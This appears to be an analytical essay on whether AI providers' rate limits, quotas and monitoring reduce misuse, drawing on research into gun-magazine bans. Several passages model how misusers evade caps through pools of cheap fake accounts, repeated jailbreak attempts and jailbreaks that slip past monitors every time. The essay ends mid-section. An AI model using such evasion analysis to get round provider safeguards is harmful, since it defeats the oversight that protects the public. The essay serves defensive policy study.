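# Do Rate and Throughput Limits on AI Systems Reduce the Scale of Misuse?

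## What the limits are and why gun-magazine research bears on them

Rate and throughput limits cap how much a customer can use an AI company's models in a given time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all set them. The limits restrict how many requests a customer can send per minute, how much text the model will read and write, how much work can wait in a queue and, in some cases, how much the customer can spend per month. They limit throughput, which is the amount of work a user gets from an AI system per unit of time, counted in requests, finished tasks or tokens (the fragments of words that language models process).

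The caps bear on safety because some people use AI to do harm. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, define misuse as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes", which excludes accidents and incompetence. They list rate limits among the measures against large-scale abuse of image generators. A fraudster who can send ten messages an hour will probably defraud fewer people than one who can send ten thousand. But the fraudster can wait, open more accounts or move to a model without limits, and then the cap may only have delayed the harm or moved it elsewhere.

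Criminologists and public-health researchers have argued for decades about whether laws that limit the capacity of gun magazines make mass shootings less deadly. That question is similar to the one about AI limits, and their methods and disagreements are partly useful for thinking about it.

### Four kinds of limit

A rate limit caps requests or tokens over a short period, usually a minute. A quota caps total use over a longer one, such as a day, a week or a month. A batch limit caps how much a user can submit at once or run in parallel. A speed throttle slows the replies down on purpose without refusing any. (Engineers often say "throttling" when they mean a rate limit, which confuses matters.)

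Suppose someone wants a model to write 12,000 personalised messages, one per exchange (a request and its reply). A reply normally takes five seconds.

- Under a rate limit of 20 requests a minute, the job takes 600 minutes, or ten hours.
- Under a quota of 1,000 requests a day, it takes twelve days. If the rate limit applies as well, the user spends each day's allowance in 50 minutes and then waits for the reset.
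- A batch limit of 100 requests in parallel barely matters by itself, since 120 rounds of five seconds come to ten minutes.
- A speed throttle that stretches each reply to a full minute turns those ten minutes into two hours. If the provider also cuts the batch limit to one request at a time, the same throttle makes the job last 12,000 minutes, more than eight days.

A speed throttle is weak unless it is combined with a tight batch limit. Someone who needs only fifteen replies would hardly notice any of these limits.

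Real services apply several limits at once. In Google's example, which also uses a limit of 20 requests a minute, the twenty-first request within the minute returns an error even if the customer has tokens left. Google also resets daily quotas at midnight Pacific time and allows 100 concurrent batch requests. Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists a monthly spend cap, $500 on the lowest standard tier, which amounts to a quota in dollars. OpenAI also restricts how quickly traffic may grow. Its rule of thumb is that customers who have reached a million input tokens a minute should add no more than 50% every 15 minutes, and a customer who speeds up too abruptly can get an error while still under the per-minute limit.

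### Accounts, actors and the reasons for the caps

The limits apply to accounts rather than to the individual people who do harm. OpenAI sets its limits at the organisation and project level, "not user level". Anthropic sets them for organisations, and Google sets them for projects, so all the access keys in one project share one allowance. An organisation here is a customer account, which may belong to a bank or a single student.

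A company that builds a chatbot on OpenAI's API (the channel through which a customer's software sends requests to the model) may serve thousands of people from its organisation's single allowance, and one malicious user could use a large share of it. OpenAI therefore advises such companies to cap each user's usage by the day, week or month, and to consider a hard stop or a manual review for anyone who exceeds the cap. Google's *Rate limits and quotas*, which covers its tools for app developers, also describes a separate limit per user.

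The mismatch also occurs in reverse, when one actor controls many accounts (an account pool) and keeps each under its own limit. Security researchers call this general technique a Sybil attack. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a review of twenty mechanisms for governing AI models while they run, lists "distributed Sybil queries" among the threats that users pose. In the example above, twelve accounts sending 1,000 requests each can finish the twelve-day job in 50 minutes without exceeding their limits.

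A limit per real-world actor would close that gap, but the provider would have to know who is behind every account. Ansari notes that providers authenticate accounts and trace requests, which falls short of the full know-your-customer checks that financial regulators require. A cap across a whole service would apply however many accounts someone held. The nearest thing to it today is a physical constraint. When a model is overloaded, OpenAI returns an error that is unrelated to the customer's own allowance and stops honest users as well as dishonest ones.

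Ansari includes rate limiting among the mechanisms designed against misuse by ordinary users. Ansari judges thirteen of the twenty mechanisms adequate against users with few resources, but only three adequate against users with the resources of a state. These are one researcher's structured judgements of how well each mechanism covers a threat, not measurements of harm prevented.

Most of these caps would exist even if nobody misused a model, because the chips that run models are scarce and expensive. OpenAI gives three reasons for its limits: protection against abuse, fair access for all customers, and control of the load on its servers. Its example of abuse is someone flooding the service with requests to overload it, which is a different problem from someone using the model to defraud people. Google gives a similar list and adds spending limits to guard against unexpected charges. Anthropic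 mentions misuse first and capacity second, and it starts new organisations below its standard limits partly to prevent fraud.

For the other limits, "by-product" seems a fair description. OpenAI and Google raise allowances as customers spend more, but customers who spend a lot are not necessarily safe. If chips and money determine the cap, there is no particular reason to expect it to be near the volume at which misuse becomes dangerous.

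### Incidence, severity and substitution

Incidence is how often harmful events happen, and severity is how much harm each event does. The Rockefeller Institute (2021) considered the two separately in a policy brief on mass public shootings. Gun permit laws looked promising for reducing the rate of shootings, and bans on large magazines for reducing the number of victims. Someone who studied only the number of shootings might have concluded that the magazine bans did nothing.

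A policy can also move severity and incidence in opposite directions. For example, a cap on requests might cut the reach of ten monthly phishing campaigns from 1,000 people each to 500. If the criminals respond by running twenty campaigns a month, severity halves and incidence doubles, but the emails still reach 10,000 people.

Substitution is a switch to another tool, account or method when a restriction closes off the first. A restriction still has some effect if the substitute is slower, more expensive or less reliable. CBS News' *What happens if assault-style weapons and high-capacity magazines are banned?* describes how buyers kept their access to assault-style weapons under bans: some already owned them, some bought them in states without a ban, and manufacturers modified the designs until the ban no longer applied. An AI user who reaches a cap can switch to another provider or download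 an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can copy and run on their own hardware, where the developer's limits do not apply.

### Magazines and the case for limiting them

A magazine holds a gun's rounds (cartridges) and feeds them into the firing chamber. On most modern semi-automatic weapons it is detachable, so the shooter can quickly replace an empty magazine with another. American laws usually define a large-capacity magazine (LCM) as one that holds more than 10 rounds. New Jersey's law, which the federal Third Circuit appeals court reviewed in 2026, used that definition. AR-15 rifles typically come with 20- or 30-round magazines.

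An LCM law limits the size of each magazine but not the amount of ammunition, so someone with ten lawful 10-round magazines still has 100 rounds to fire. These laws also differ in how they treat existing magazines. The federal ban in force from September 1994 to September 2004 exempted any magazine that its owner lawfully possessed before the law, according to Everytown's *Assault Weapons and High-Capacity Magazines*. But when New Jersey lowered its limit from 15 rounds to 10 in 2018, owners had to surrender their larger magazines, transfer them to someone with a special permit, disable them or permanently modify them, according to the Duke Center for Firearms Law's *Third Circuit Strikes Down New Jersey’s Restrictions on Semi-Automatic Rifles* (2026).

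These laws are meant to make shooters pause to reload. A shooter who fires 100 rounds from a single 100-round magazine never has to reload, but one with 10-round magazines has to reload nine times. During each pause people can run, hide or tackle the shooter, and the shooter fires fewer bullets before the police arrive. The Educational Fund to Stop Gun Violence's *Assault Weapons and Large Capacity Magazines* describes a gunman whom civilians stopped as he tried to reload. It also describes the 2019 attack in Dayton, Ohio, where a man with a 100-round magazine killed nine people and wounded 27 in 32 seconds. If each of those 36 people was hit by a separate bullet, a shooter with 10-round magazines would have had to reload at least three times to hit them all.

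The Fund is an advocacy group and chose cases that suit its argument, so the cases illustrate the mechanism but don't show how often it operates. Andrew Morral, who helped write a large review of gun-policy research at the research organisation RAND, was more guarded. He told CBS News that magazine bans would plausibly reduce the number of bullets fired in a short time, but called the evidence that bans on magazines and assault weapons reduce mass shootings or deaths "limited".

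The law on LCMs is unsettled. In June 2025, the Duke Center for Firearms Law's *An Update on Challenges to State Assault Weapon and Magazine Bans* (2025) counted fourteen states, plus the District of Columbia, that restricted possession of them. The District's highest court held its ban invalid in March 2026, according to *By George! Washington, D.C.’s Magazine Ban Invalidated by District’s Highest Court* (2026), published by the gun-lobby group NRA-ILA. The Third Circuit struck down New Jersey's ban in July. Both rulings were based on the constitutional right to bear arms and did not settle whether the laws save lives.

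### How far the comparison goes

| Guns | AI models | What they have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Magazine size | Batch limit | How much an actor can do before stopping |
| Time to reload | Waiting period until the allowance refills | A pause that someone else might use |
| Spare magazines or a second gun | Account pool | Extra capacity that the actor prepares in advance |
| Magazines already owned | Open-weight models already downloaded | Stock that a new rule reaches badly or not at all |

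Both kinds of rule also mainly affect people who mean no harm. Anderljung and Hazell argue that nearly every attempt to stop bad uses of AI hinders good ones too, which they call the "Misuse-Use Tradeoff."

Reloading a gun and waiting for a usage limit to reset are less alike than the table suggests. A daily quota does work like a magazine, allowing a burst of use and then forcing a stop. But Anthropic uses a token bucket, which refills the allowance continuously, so a limit of 60 requests a minute may be enforced as one request a second. This resembles a lower rate of fire, which slows the user without forcing a stop to reload. Pauses are also less useful to the targets of AI misuse. People at a shooting know that they are under attack, but the targets of a phishing campaign usually do not, so a pause only delays the campaign unless the provider or another defender has noticed it and can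 use the extra time.

Magazines and models already in circulation are a problem for both kinds of limit. The Third Circuit relied on a figure of over 100 million 30-round AR-15 magazines in circulation. The Duke Center for Firearms Law points out that this figure came from the plaintiffs because New Jersey had offered no data of its own. A state can still order owners to hand in a physical object, but a model file is harder to recall, and Ansari observes that a model running on someone's own machine has no shared monitoring. Its safeguards can also be easy to remove. Anderljung and Hazell note that users of early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion could disable the safety filter by deleting a few lines of code.

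The comparison is also weaker because AI output can be copied. A round of ammunition works once, but a scammer can send one model-written email to a million addresses, and malicious code can run on any number of machines, without another request to the model. A cap on requests limits how many different outputs the model produces but doesn't prevent people from copying them. I expect a cap to matter most where every victim needs fresh output, such as a tailored message or a live conversation.

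AI limits have an advantage over magazine limits because AI providers can monitor how their products are used, whereas magazine manufacturers learn nothing about what buyers do with theirs. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) acknowledges that developers can track the use of hosted models and cut off access, but argues that such controls fail once capable models are widely available. Ansari describes how Anthropic escalates from throttling an account to suspending it and then terminating it. Providers can also change a quota without new equipment, while New Jersey needed a statute for its magazine limit and then spent eight years defending it in court.

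A limit can therefore prevent some misuse as well as delay it. Suppose a provider needs three days to notice the account that is writing 12,000 messages. With a quota of 1,000 a day, the account has produced 3,000 by then, and the provider prevents the other 9,000. With only the limit of 20 a minute, the account finishes on the first day. The pool of twelve accounts defeats both limits unless the provider can link the accounts before they finish.

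The comparison with magazines is weakest where one AI output can matter more than a thousand others, because rounds of ammunition are roughly alike in the harm they can do. Anderljung and Hazell describe how two researchers in 2021 turned a drug-discovery program towards toxic molecules. In a few hours, on a 2015 MacBook, it listed more than 40,000, some of which it predicted to be deadlier than the nerve agent VX. The researchers had built the program from public data and software, so no provider's cap applied. A cap would have done little anyway, since a poisoner needs only one molecule and the means to make it. Anderljung and Hazell think controls on synthesis and materials probably matter more in such cases. Spear phishing, which means sending fraudulent messages tailored to each target, is much closer to the magazine case, because an attacker who wants more victims has to ask the model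 for more messages.

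## How harm depends on volume: simple models

How much a cap can limit the harm from a phisher or a poisoner depends on how harm grows with volume, the number of useful outputs an actor gets from an AI system over a whole campaign. The models of harm in this section are crude, and the numbers in the examples are illustrative unless a source is named.

### Four shapes of harm

| Shape | Example | Harm H at volume V | Effect of halving V |
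|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | Scam messages, each to a new target | H = a × V | Halves the harm |
| Saturating | Persuasion of one audience | H = M × (1 − e^(−V/s)) | Small if V is far above s, close to half if V is far below it |
| Threshold | A project that needs a minimum amount of work, W | H = 0 below W, and M from W upwards | Prevents everything if V falls below W, otherwise nothing |
| Single-output | One dangerous answer | H = M as soon as V reaches 1 | None, if the model answers reliably |

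Here a is the harm each output does, M is the most harm the campaign can do, and s sets how quickly the campaign works through its audience.

The harm from much of cybercrime is roughly proportional to the number of attempts. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates the yearly damage from a type of attack by multiplying four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage when it does. If ten groups each make 200 attempts a year, and 5% of those succeed and cost the victim $1 million each, the expected damage is $100 million. A cap that halves the attempts reduces it to $50 million, provided the other three factors stay the same.

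Halving the number of attempts may not halve the damage. A group with fewer attempts will probably use them on its best targets, so it gives up the least profitable attacks and the damage falls by less than half. Murray and colleagues also found that AI adds to risk through all four factors, and a cap does not reduce the help that makes each attack more likely to succeed. Their nine cybersecurity experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attempts, than about probabilities. This makes it harder to set a cap, because a cap works by limiting attempts. The researchers also advise against basing decisions on their exact figures.

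The harm from persuading a fixed audience levels off as volume grows, because the persuader runs out of people who might still change their minds. If V is five times s, the campaign does 99% of the harm it can do, and halving V only reduces that to 92%.

Finding an audience may limit a persuader more than producing messages does. For *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) spent $199.74 on social-media adverts inviting people to talk to a chatbot, and got 55 conversations. Each conversation cost about $0.05 for the model and more than $3.60 for recruitment. They estimate a total cost of $74 per persuaded voter, of which about $1 is for the model. If limits made access to the model ten times as expensive, the total would rise to about $83, still below the $100 they estimate for ordinary campaign advertising. Recruiting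 through Prolific, a platform for paid survey-takers, was cheaper, but Prolific has only about 110,000 active users in the United States, and a campaign that talked to all of them would gain an estimated 5,500 votes.

Those experiments found chatbots about as persuasive as campaign adverts. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that newer models are more persuasive than the adverts. This raises the ceiling, M, but the campaign still has to find people who are willing to talk to a chatbot.

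More contact does not necessarily persuade more, either. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 people, some of whom used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. The two treatments differed in more than volume, so the experiment does not measure the saturating curve, but it is evidence against the idea that the effects of repeated contact simply add up. Limiting an AI's speed might reduce persuasion more than capping its volume. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) cut an AI's effect by 4.2 percentage points when they slowed and shortened its replies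 to human levels.

Caps look most powerful against projects that cause harm only once the actor has completed a certain number of exchanges. If a project needs 2,000 exchanges, limiting the actor to 1,900 prevents all of the harm, while allowing 2,000 prevents none. Real thresholds are less sharp. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a curve on which a novice's chance of success rises with the time spent on the project. In its hypothetical case, experts judge that a novice would not benefit from more than three answered requests a day, presumably because the rest of the work is slow. A quota of 1,000 requests a day would never affect that novice, and a cap low enough to do so would also affect most ordinary users.

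If a single output is enough to cause harm and the model gives it when asked, no usable cap prevents that harm. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to show safeguards are adequate where a few requests can do serious damage. If the model usually refuses, volume matters because the actor needs many attempts.

### Accounts, caps and detection

The volume an actor obtains is

V = k × c × D

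for k accounts, a cap of c outputs per account per day, and D days before the provider closes each account. Suppose a scammer wants 1,000,000 messages, the cap is 500 a day and accounts last four days. Each account yields 2,000 messages, so the scammer needs 500 accounts. Halving the cap doubles that to 1,000, and so does halving the survival time. If the provider does both, the scammer needs 2,000.

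Here k is the total number of accounts the campaign uses up, regardless of how many are open at once. A scammer who goes through 500 accounts can finish in four days by running them all together or in 40 days by running 50 at a time, and k is 500 in both cases.

The effects of caps and detection therefore multiply. A provider that cuts both c and D to a tenth raises the number of accounts the scammer needs a hundredfold, to 50,000. Whether this deters the scammer depends on the price of an account. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives prices for the text-message verification that a fake account usually requires. Over the year to July 2025, the average was $0.26 in the United States and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards cost more and buyers face photo ID rules. At the American price, 500 accounts cost $130 and 50,000 cost $13,000.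 At the Japanese price, they cost $2,465 and $246,500.

These prices are for online platforms in general, and fake accounts will cost more at an AI provider that also requires a payment card or an identity document. Some sellers are also unreliable. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, one large seller's verifications worked only 21% of the time, though another's worked more than 90% of the time.

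An account pays for itself if the money it brings in exceeds its price. That money is the daily message cap, c, times the account's life in days, D, times the average value of a message. If each message earns the scammer one cent on average, an account that lasts four days under a cap of 500 messages a day brings in $20.

- If accounts cost $0.26, even a cap of 50 a day leaves a comfortable profit, since the account still earns $2.
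- If they cost $10, the scammer makes money at 500 a day and loses it at 50.
- If they cost $50, the scammer loses money at either cap.

The cap therefore determines the outcome only when accounts are moderately priced. The provider would need extreme limits if accounts were very cheap, and could set generous limits for everyone if they were expensive. This is a reason to consider the price of an account before debating the exact cap.

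The formula also treats c and D as independent, which they often aren't. It works well when accounts close after a roughly fixed time, for example because victims complain after a few days or a stolen card stops working. But if a monitor checks the messages and each one has a 1% chance of raising an alarm, an account will send 100 messages on average before the first alarm, whatever the cap is. If the provider halves the cap, the account lasts twice as many days and sends the same total volume.

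Even then, the cap limits how many messages a scammer can send between the alarm and the account's closure. Suppose the scammer has sent about 100 messages when the alarm is raised, and staff take two days to review it. With a cap of 500 a day, the scammer can send another 1,000, for a total of about 1,100 per account. With a cap of 50, the total is about 200. The benefit shrinks if alarms are rare, and Anderljung and Hazell point out that a phishing email can be hard to tell from an innocent marketing email. If only one message in 10,000 raises an alarm, the review period adds little to the total, because most of the messages are sent before it begins.

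### Repeated attempts at one answer

Models refuse many dangerous requests, but users can sometimes get past the refusal with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to defeat the model's safeguards. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability 0.001, the chance of at least one success is 9.5% after 100 attempts and 63% after 1,000. The median first success comes at about attempt 693, which takes seven days at a cap of 100 attempts a day per account. Halving the cap doubles this to two weeks, while an attacker with ten accounts at the original cap needs less than a day. If accounts last four days at that cap, one account allows 400 attempts and a 33% chance of success, and three accounts raise the chance to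 70%.

If an attacker needs only one successful output and each attempt has an independent 0.1% chance of producing it, the overall chance of success rises with the number of attempts and then levels off. Halving 100 attempts to 50 nearly halves the chance of success, from 9.5% to 4.9%, but halving 5,000 attempts only cuts it from 99.3% to 91.8%. A cap helps if it keeps attackers in the range where the chance is still rising steeply. Experimenters have measured such curves on real models.

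A constant p is doubtful because some prompts work much better than others. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) give each query its own probability p_i of producing the harmful output. The chance of at least one success is then one minus the product of the (1 − p_i) terms, and a few effective queries often contribute most of it. They generated large sets of queries asking how to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, and found that the highest probability in a set grows predictably with the size of the set. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. A provider that tests a few hundred prompts can easily miss the one that works. An attacker who finds that prompt will keep using it, so p will no longer be small for their later queries.

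The independence assumption is doubtful because attempts at the same question tend to fail together. Suppose a model can never be tricked on 99% of dangerous questions, while each attempt on the other 1% has a one in ten chance of success. The average p is still 0.001. But someone who picks one question at random and keeps asking it has about a 1% chance of success after either 100 or 1,000 attempts, while the simple formula gives 63% for 1,000. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains measured success rates by this kind of variation between prompts. When many prompts almost never succeed against a model, the overall success rate rises slowly with the number of attempts. One version of Meta's Llama 3 had no such prompts. Every prompt succeeded within the number of attempts allowed, and the overall success rate rose much faster.

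The probability p also changes over time, rising as attackers learn from failures and falling as providers repair weaknesses. Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer that updates its models and filters every 24 hours with newly discovered jailbreaks. If that developer capped attempts at 100 a day, an attacker would face a somewhat different defence after every hundred attempts. Even when an attempt succeeds, a novice who has collected several confident but contradictory answers may not know which one is right.

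### When a delay reduces harm

A rate limit lowers the total harm from a campaign only if something stops the campaign before it finishes. Suppose a scammer has one account and a list of 100,000 people to message. At 1,000 messages a day the campaign takes 100 days, and at 500 a day it takes 200. If nothing stops the scammer sooner, all 100,000 people get the message in both cases, and the lower limit only delays the harm.

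Detection can end a campaign early, as in the earlier example of the provider that notices an account after three days. An election can also end one, because messages meant to change votes are no use to the sender after election day. If election day is 40 days off, the lower cap halves the audience from 40,000 to 20,000. A software patch can end a hacking campaign, but only on machines whose owners install it. In general, the total is the size of the list or the daily volume times the days available, whichever is smaller. A patch that arrives on day 250 doesn't change the scammer's total at either cap.

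Attackers may also give up. Clymer and colleagues build this into their model of risk, which is

R = a × h × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is now the number of attempts a year, h is the damage from a successful one, p(t) is the chance of success after time t, and f(t) describes how much time different people are willing to invest. Safeguards add the time it takes to evade them, so the same progress takes longer and fewer people see it through. A cap that really slowed the work would have a similar effect. If half of all would-be attackers would persist with a project for 30 days but only a tenth would persist for 120, a cap that makes the project take four times as long prevents four-fifths of the completed projects. Nobody seems to know what f(t) looks like for real attackers, and the most dedicated ones, who are probably the most dangerous, are the least likely to give up.

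Delay can also give the provider time to respond. Clymer and colleagues simulate what happens if someone discovers a universal jailbreak, which makes the model as useful to an attacker as one without safeguards. With their example settings, the risk takes three months to rise above the acceptable level, so a developer that can fix the problem or restrict access within one month would respond in time. One month would be too slow if the jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days, and Clymer and colleagues leave such fast threats as an open question. A rate limit could in principle slow such an attack enough for the developer to respond, but only if the attack needs a lot of output.

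### Managing misuse when models can be tricked

Ryan Greenblatt argues in *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* that a provider could prevent catastrophic misuse even if users can jailbreak its models. Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, published the piece when GPT-4 and Claude 2 were current models. The argument depends heavily on volume and treats bioweapons and large-scale cybercrime differently.

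For bioweapons, Greenblatt imagines a small team without top experts that gets stuck where an expert could have helped. The team would need the equivalent of many hours of advice, which he takes to mean at least hundreds and possibly thousands of queries. Each query gives the provider another chance to catch the team, and catching one is enough for it to ban the user and call in the FBI. He would remove biology from the main model's training data and offer a separate biology model to customers who prove their identity, at perhaps five times the usual price. Several AI monitors would score each query, and human experts would read the most suspicious ones.

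Monitors can miss most harmful queries and still be likely to catch a user who sends many. Suppose staff can read only 0.1% of queries, a harmful query has a 5% chance of being among them, and the project takes 100 queries. The chance of catching the user is then 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%. The formula is the same as for repeated attempts, but here repetition helps the provider.

The argument works much better for the threshold shape than for the single-output shape. With the same monitors, the chance of catching the user is 79% if the project takes 30 queries, 40% if it takes ten and 5% if it takes one. Greenblatt concedes in a footnote that AIs might help through occasional, really good answers, in which case between one and 30 queries would be dangerous. He doubts that this would help a bioterrorist much but says it might be a crux. It seems to be the main crux, and it matters more as models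 get better at answering hard questions in one go.

Independence is a problem here too, because a jailbreak that gets past the monitors once may get past them every time. If one attacker in ten has a jailbreak that always works, the overall chance of catching an attacker can't exceed 90%, however many queries the project takes. Greenblatt proposes using monitors that differ from one another and are given randomly altered versions of the text, and banning people before they can practise. He would also hire teams of experts to attack the system and check that they can't complete about 50 varied queries without a very high chance of being caught. The result of that test matters more than the 99.4% figure, which is only a calculation.

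He also calculates that if more than 200 people try, each with a 0.6% chance of escape, one of them would probably succeed. He proposes that the provider shut down the biology model or make the monitoring much more reliable once more than three FBI investigations are open.

Greenblatt relies on monitors and bans more than on rate limits, but the plan needs some limit on speed. A user who can send 100 queries in a minute will have all the answers before anyone has read the first one. If human review takes two days, a cap of 100 queries a day is still too loose, but a cap of ten a day limits the user to 20 more answers after the first alarm. Greenblatt suggests pausing users who have many queries waiting for review, which would have the same effect and inconvenience other users less.

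Harm from cybercrime is closer to proportional to volume. Thousands of people already hack for a living, so unless AI is far better than they are, Greenblatt expects it to do damage mainly by making their labour cheaper. He suggests that keeping the damage below $100 million might only require keeping criminal queries below about 100,000, which works out to $1,000 of damage per query. The provider can then let some criminals through, because blocking 90% of the queries prevents roughly 90% of the damage. By contrast, a bioweapons monitor that missed one team in ten would be a disaster.

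The main model has to be good at programming, so the provider can't move the dangerous knowledge to a separate service, and checking every customer's identity may be impractical. Greenblatt proposes that the provider estimate the total number of criminal queries and start checking identities if the implied damage gets too high. Until then, bans do little, because someone who loses an account can buy another, possibly for less than a dollar. The figure of $1,000 per query is also an average. One query that uncovers a serious flaw in widely used software could do more damage than 100,000 queries that polish phishing emails, so that part of cybercrime is closer to the single-output case.

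## Magazine laws and death tolls: comparisons between states and over time

Magazine laws allow a partial check on whether real caps have reduced harm, whereas formulas can only show when a cap could. Some American states passed such laws and others did not, and a federal ban was in force from 1994 to 2004, so researchers can compare places and periods with and without a limit.

Four studies matter most. *The Effect of Large-Capacity Magazine Bans on High-Fatality Mass Shootings, 1990–2017* (Klarevas, Conner and Hemenway, 2019) covers shootings that killed six or more victims. Siegel and colleagues (2020) studied public shootings with at least four deaths. Rocque, Duwe and colleagues (2021) describe that study, which is their own, in *Policy Solutions to Address Mass Shootings*, the Rockefeller Institute brief mentioned earlier. *Evidence concerning the regulation of firearms design, sale,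 and carrying* (Webster, McCourt and colleagues, 2020) compares several kinds of gun law. *Public Mass Shootings* (Lundberg, 2024) examines only the federal ban.

| Study | Shootings counted | Period | Comparison | Result for magazine bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klarevas and colleagues | 69, each with six or more killed | 1990–2017 | States and years, with federal and state bans combined and then apart | Fewer shootings and fewer deaths |
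| Siegel and colleagues | 155, each in public with four or more killed | 1976–2018 | States and years, with eight gun laws | No detectable change in the number of shootings, fewer victims in each |
| Webster and colleagues | Fatal mass shootings in FBI records and other databases | 1984–2017 | States and years, with several gun laws | Fewer shootings |
| Lundberg | 184, each in public with four or more killed | 1966–2022 | National trend before, during and after the federal ban | Fewer shootings than the earlier trend implied (magazine and weapon bans together) |

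### Death tolls with and without large magazines

Klarevas and colleagues found that the shooter used an LCM in 44 of the 69 attacks and did not in 16. They could not tell in the other nine. Attacks with an LCM killed an average of 11.8 victims, 62% more than the average of 7.3 in attacks without one.

This difference is not an estimate of what a ban would achieve, because someone who wants to kill as many people as possible will probably choose larger magazines, as Klarevas and colleagues suspect. Some of the extra deaths would then reflect the shooter's intentions. The average also depends heavily on two attacks, in Orlando (49 deaths) and Las Vegas (58). Without them the difference shrinks to about 35%. The medians are much closer, at 8 deaths with an LCM and 7 without. But magazine limits are meant to prevent attacks like those two, so leaving them out would also be a mistake.

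The effect of the laws is a separate question. Klarevas and colleagues compared states with and without a ban in force, counting every state as a ban state during the federal ban:

| | No ban, 1990–2017 | Ban, 1990–2017 | No ban, 2005–2017 | Ban, 2005–2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shootings per billion residents per year | 11.7 | 5.1 | 13.2 | 7.4 |
| Deaths per billion residents per year | 127.4 | 41.6 | 150.6 | 69.2 |
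| Deaths per shooting | 10.9 | 8.2 | 11.4 | 9.4 |

The figures for the whole period mix differences between states with differences between decades. The figures for 2005–2017 compare only states, but their difference in deaths per shooting depends on the Orlando and Las Vegas shootings. Without those two, states without a ban averaged 9.2 deaths per shooting, slightly fewer than the 9.4 in states with one. Excluding them barely changes the difference in the number of shootings. These figures are much better evidence that bans are associated with fewer high-fatality shootings than that bans make each one less deadly.

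Klarevas and colleagues then used regression to estimate the link between bans and high-fatality shootings while holding other measured factors constant. They had 1,428 observations, one per year for each state and the District of Columbia. With federal and state bans counted together, the odds of a high-fatality shooting in a given state and year were 72% lower under a ban. The 95% confidence interval, a range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 34% to 88% lower.

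Klarevas and colleagues' estimate for deaths is implausibly large. The coefficient of −3.66 translates into 97% fewer deaths, with an interval from 80% to 99.7%, but the raw death rates differ by only about two-thirds. They acknowledge that a sample this small can exaggerate the size of an effect.

The result also becomes uncertain when state and federal bans are analyzed separately. For state bans, the odds of a high-fatality shooting were again 72% lower, but the interval ran from 95% lower to 53% higher. For the federal ban, it ran from 84% lower to 2% higher. Both estimates showed a clear reduction only for shootings in which the attacker used an LCM. A law that only changed which magazines killers used would also produce that pattern, so the figures for all shootings matter more.

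### Fewer shootings, or fewer victims in each?

Siegel and colleagues used one model to estimate the odds that a state had a mass public shooting in a given year, and another to estimate the number of victims when a shooting occurred. They left out shootings connected with robberies, drug deals or gang conflict, and controlled for factors such as divorce and unemployment.

LCM bans made no detectable difference to the odds of a shooting. But when a shooting occurred, states with a ban had 38% fewer deaths (95% interval: 12% to 57%) and 77% fewer non-fatal injuries (43% to 91%). States that required a permit to buy a gun had 60% lower odds of a shooting (32% to 76%), but no detectable difference in the number of victims when one occurred.

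The team had predicted both findings, fewer shootings under permit laws and fewer victims under LCM bans, so they are less likely to be chance results of testing eight laws against several outcomes. The size of the effect on deaths is harder to accept. These shootings killed seven people on average, and a 38% reduction would bring that to 4.3, barely above the four deaths required for a shooting to be included in the data.

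Webster and colleagues found that bans on large-capacity magazines (LCMs) were associated with significantly fewer fatal mass shootings, as were laws requiring handgun buyers to get a licence. They used negative binomial regression, a standard model for counts of events, to relate changes in state laws to changes in the yearly number of shootings. Their main source was the FBI's homicide reports, which omit some mass shootings, including those at Newtown, Aurora and Sutherland Springs. The reports also split the Virginia Tech massacre into three incidents because each entry holds at most 11 victims. The researchers supplemented them with other public databases.

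The Siegel and Webster teams both found a benefit from licences or permits and some benefit from LCM bans, and neither found a benefit from assault weapon bans. They disagree about whether LCM bans reduce the number of shootings.

Casualty thresholds explain part of the confusion. If a ban saves enough lives in an attack, the death toll can fall below the threshold and the attack drops out of the data, so the ban appears to have prevented it. This could account for the fall in incidence that Klarevas and Webster report. It can't explain why Siegel's team found no fall, because their data also had a threshold.

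A simpler explanation is that Siegel's team may have missed a real effect. As RAND's *The Gun Laws That Work, and the Gun Laws That Don't* (2022) points out, a result that is not statistically significant usually means that the study was too weak to show what the law did. The teams also counted different shootings over different periods. Their results don't rule out an effect on both incidence and severity.

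A ban could also prevent some attacks. Lundberg suggests that many mass shooters want to kill as many people as possible and may lose interest if they can't. Others dress and arm themselves like soldiers, and the equipment is part of the appeal. These explanations are plausible, but none of the four studies tested them. They matter for AI limits because a cap that deters criminals does more good than one that only makes each campaign smaller.

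### Were the states with bans safer anyway?

States that limit magazines differ from the rest in many ways, some of which could affect shootings. To account for this, Klarevas and colleagues gave each state its own baseline, which removes the effect of any difference that stays constant over the whole period. They also controlled for ten factors that change over time, including age structure, income, unemployment, imprisonment and gun ownership. They estimated gun ownership from the share of suicides committed with a gun.

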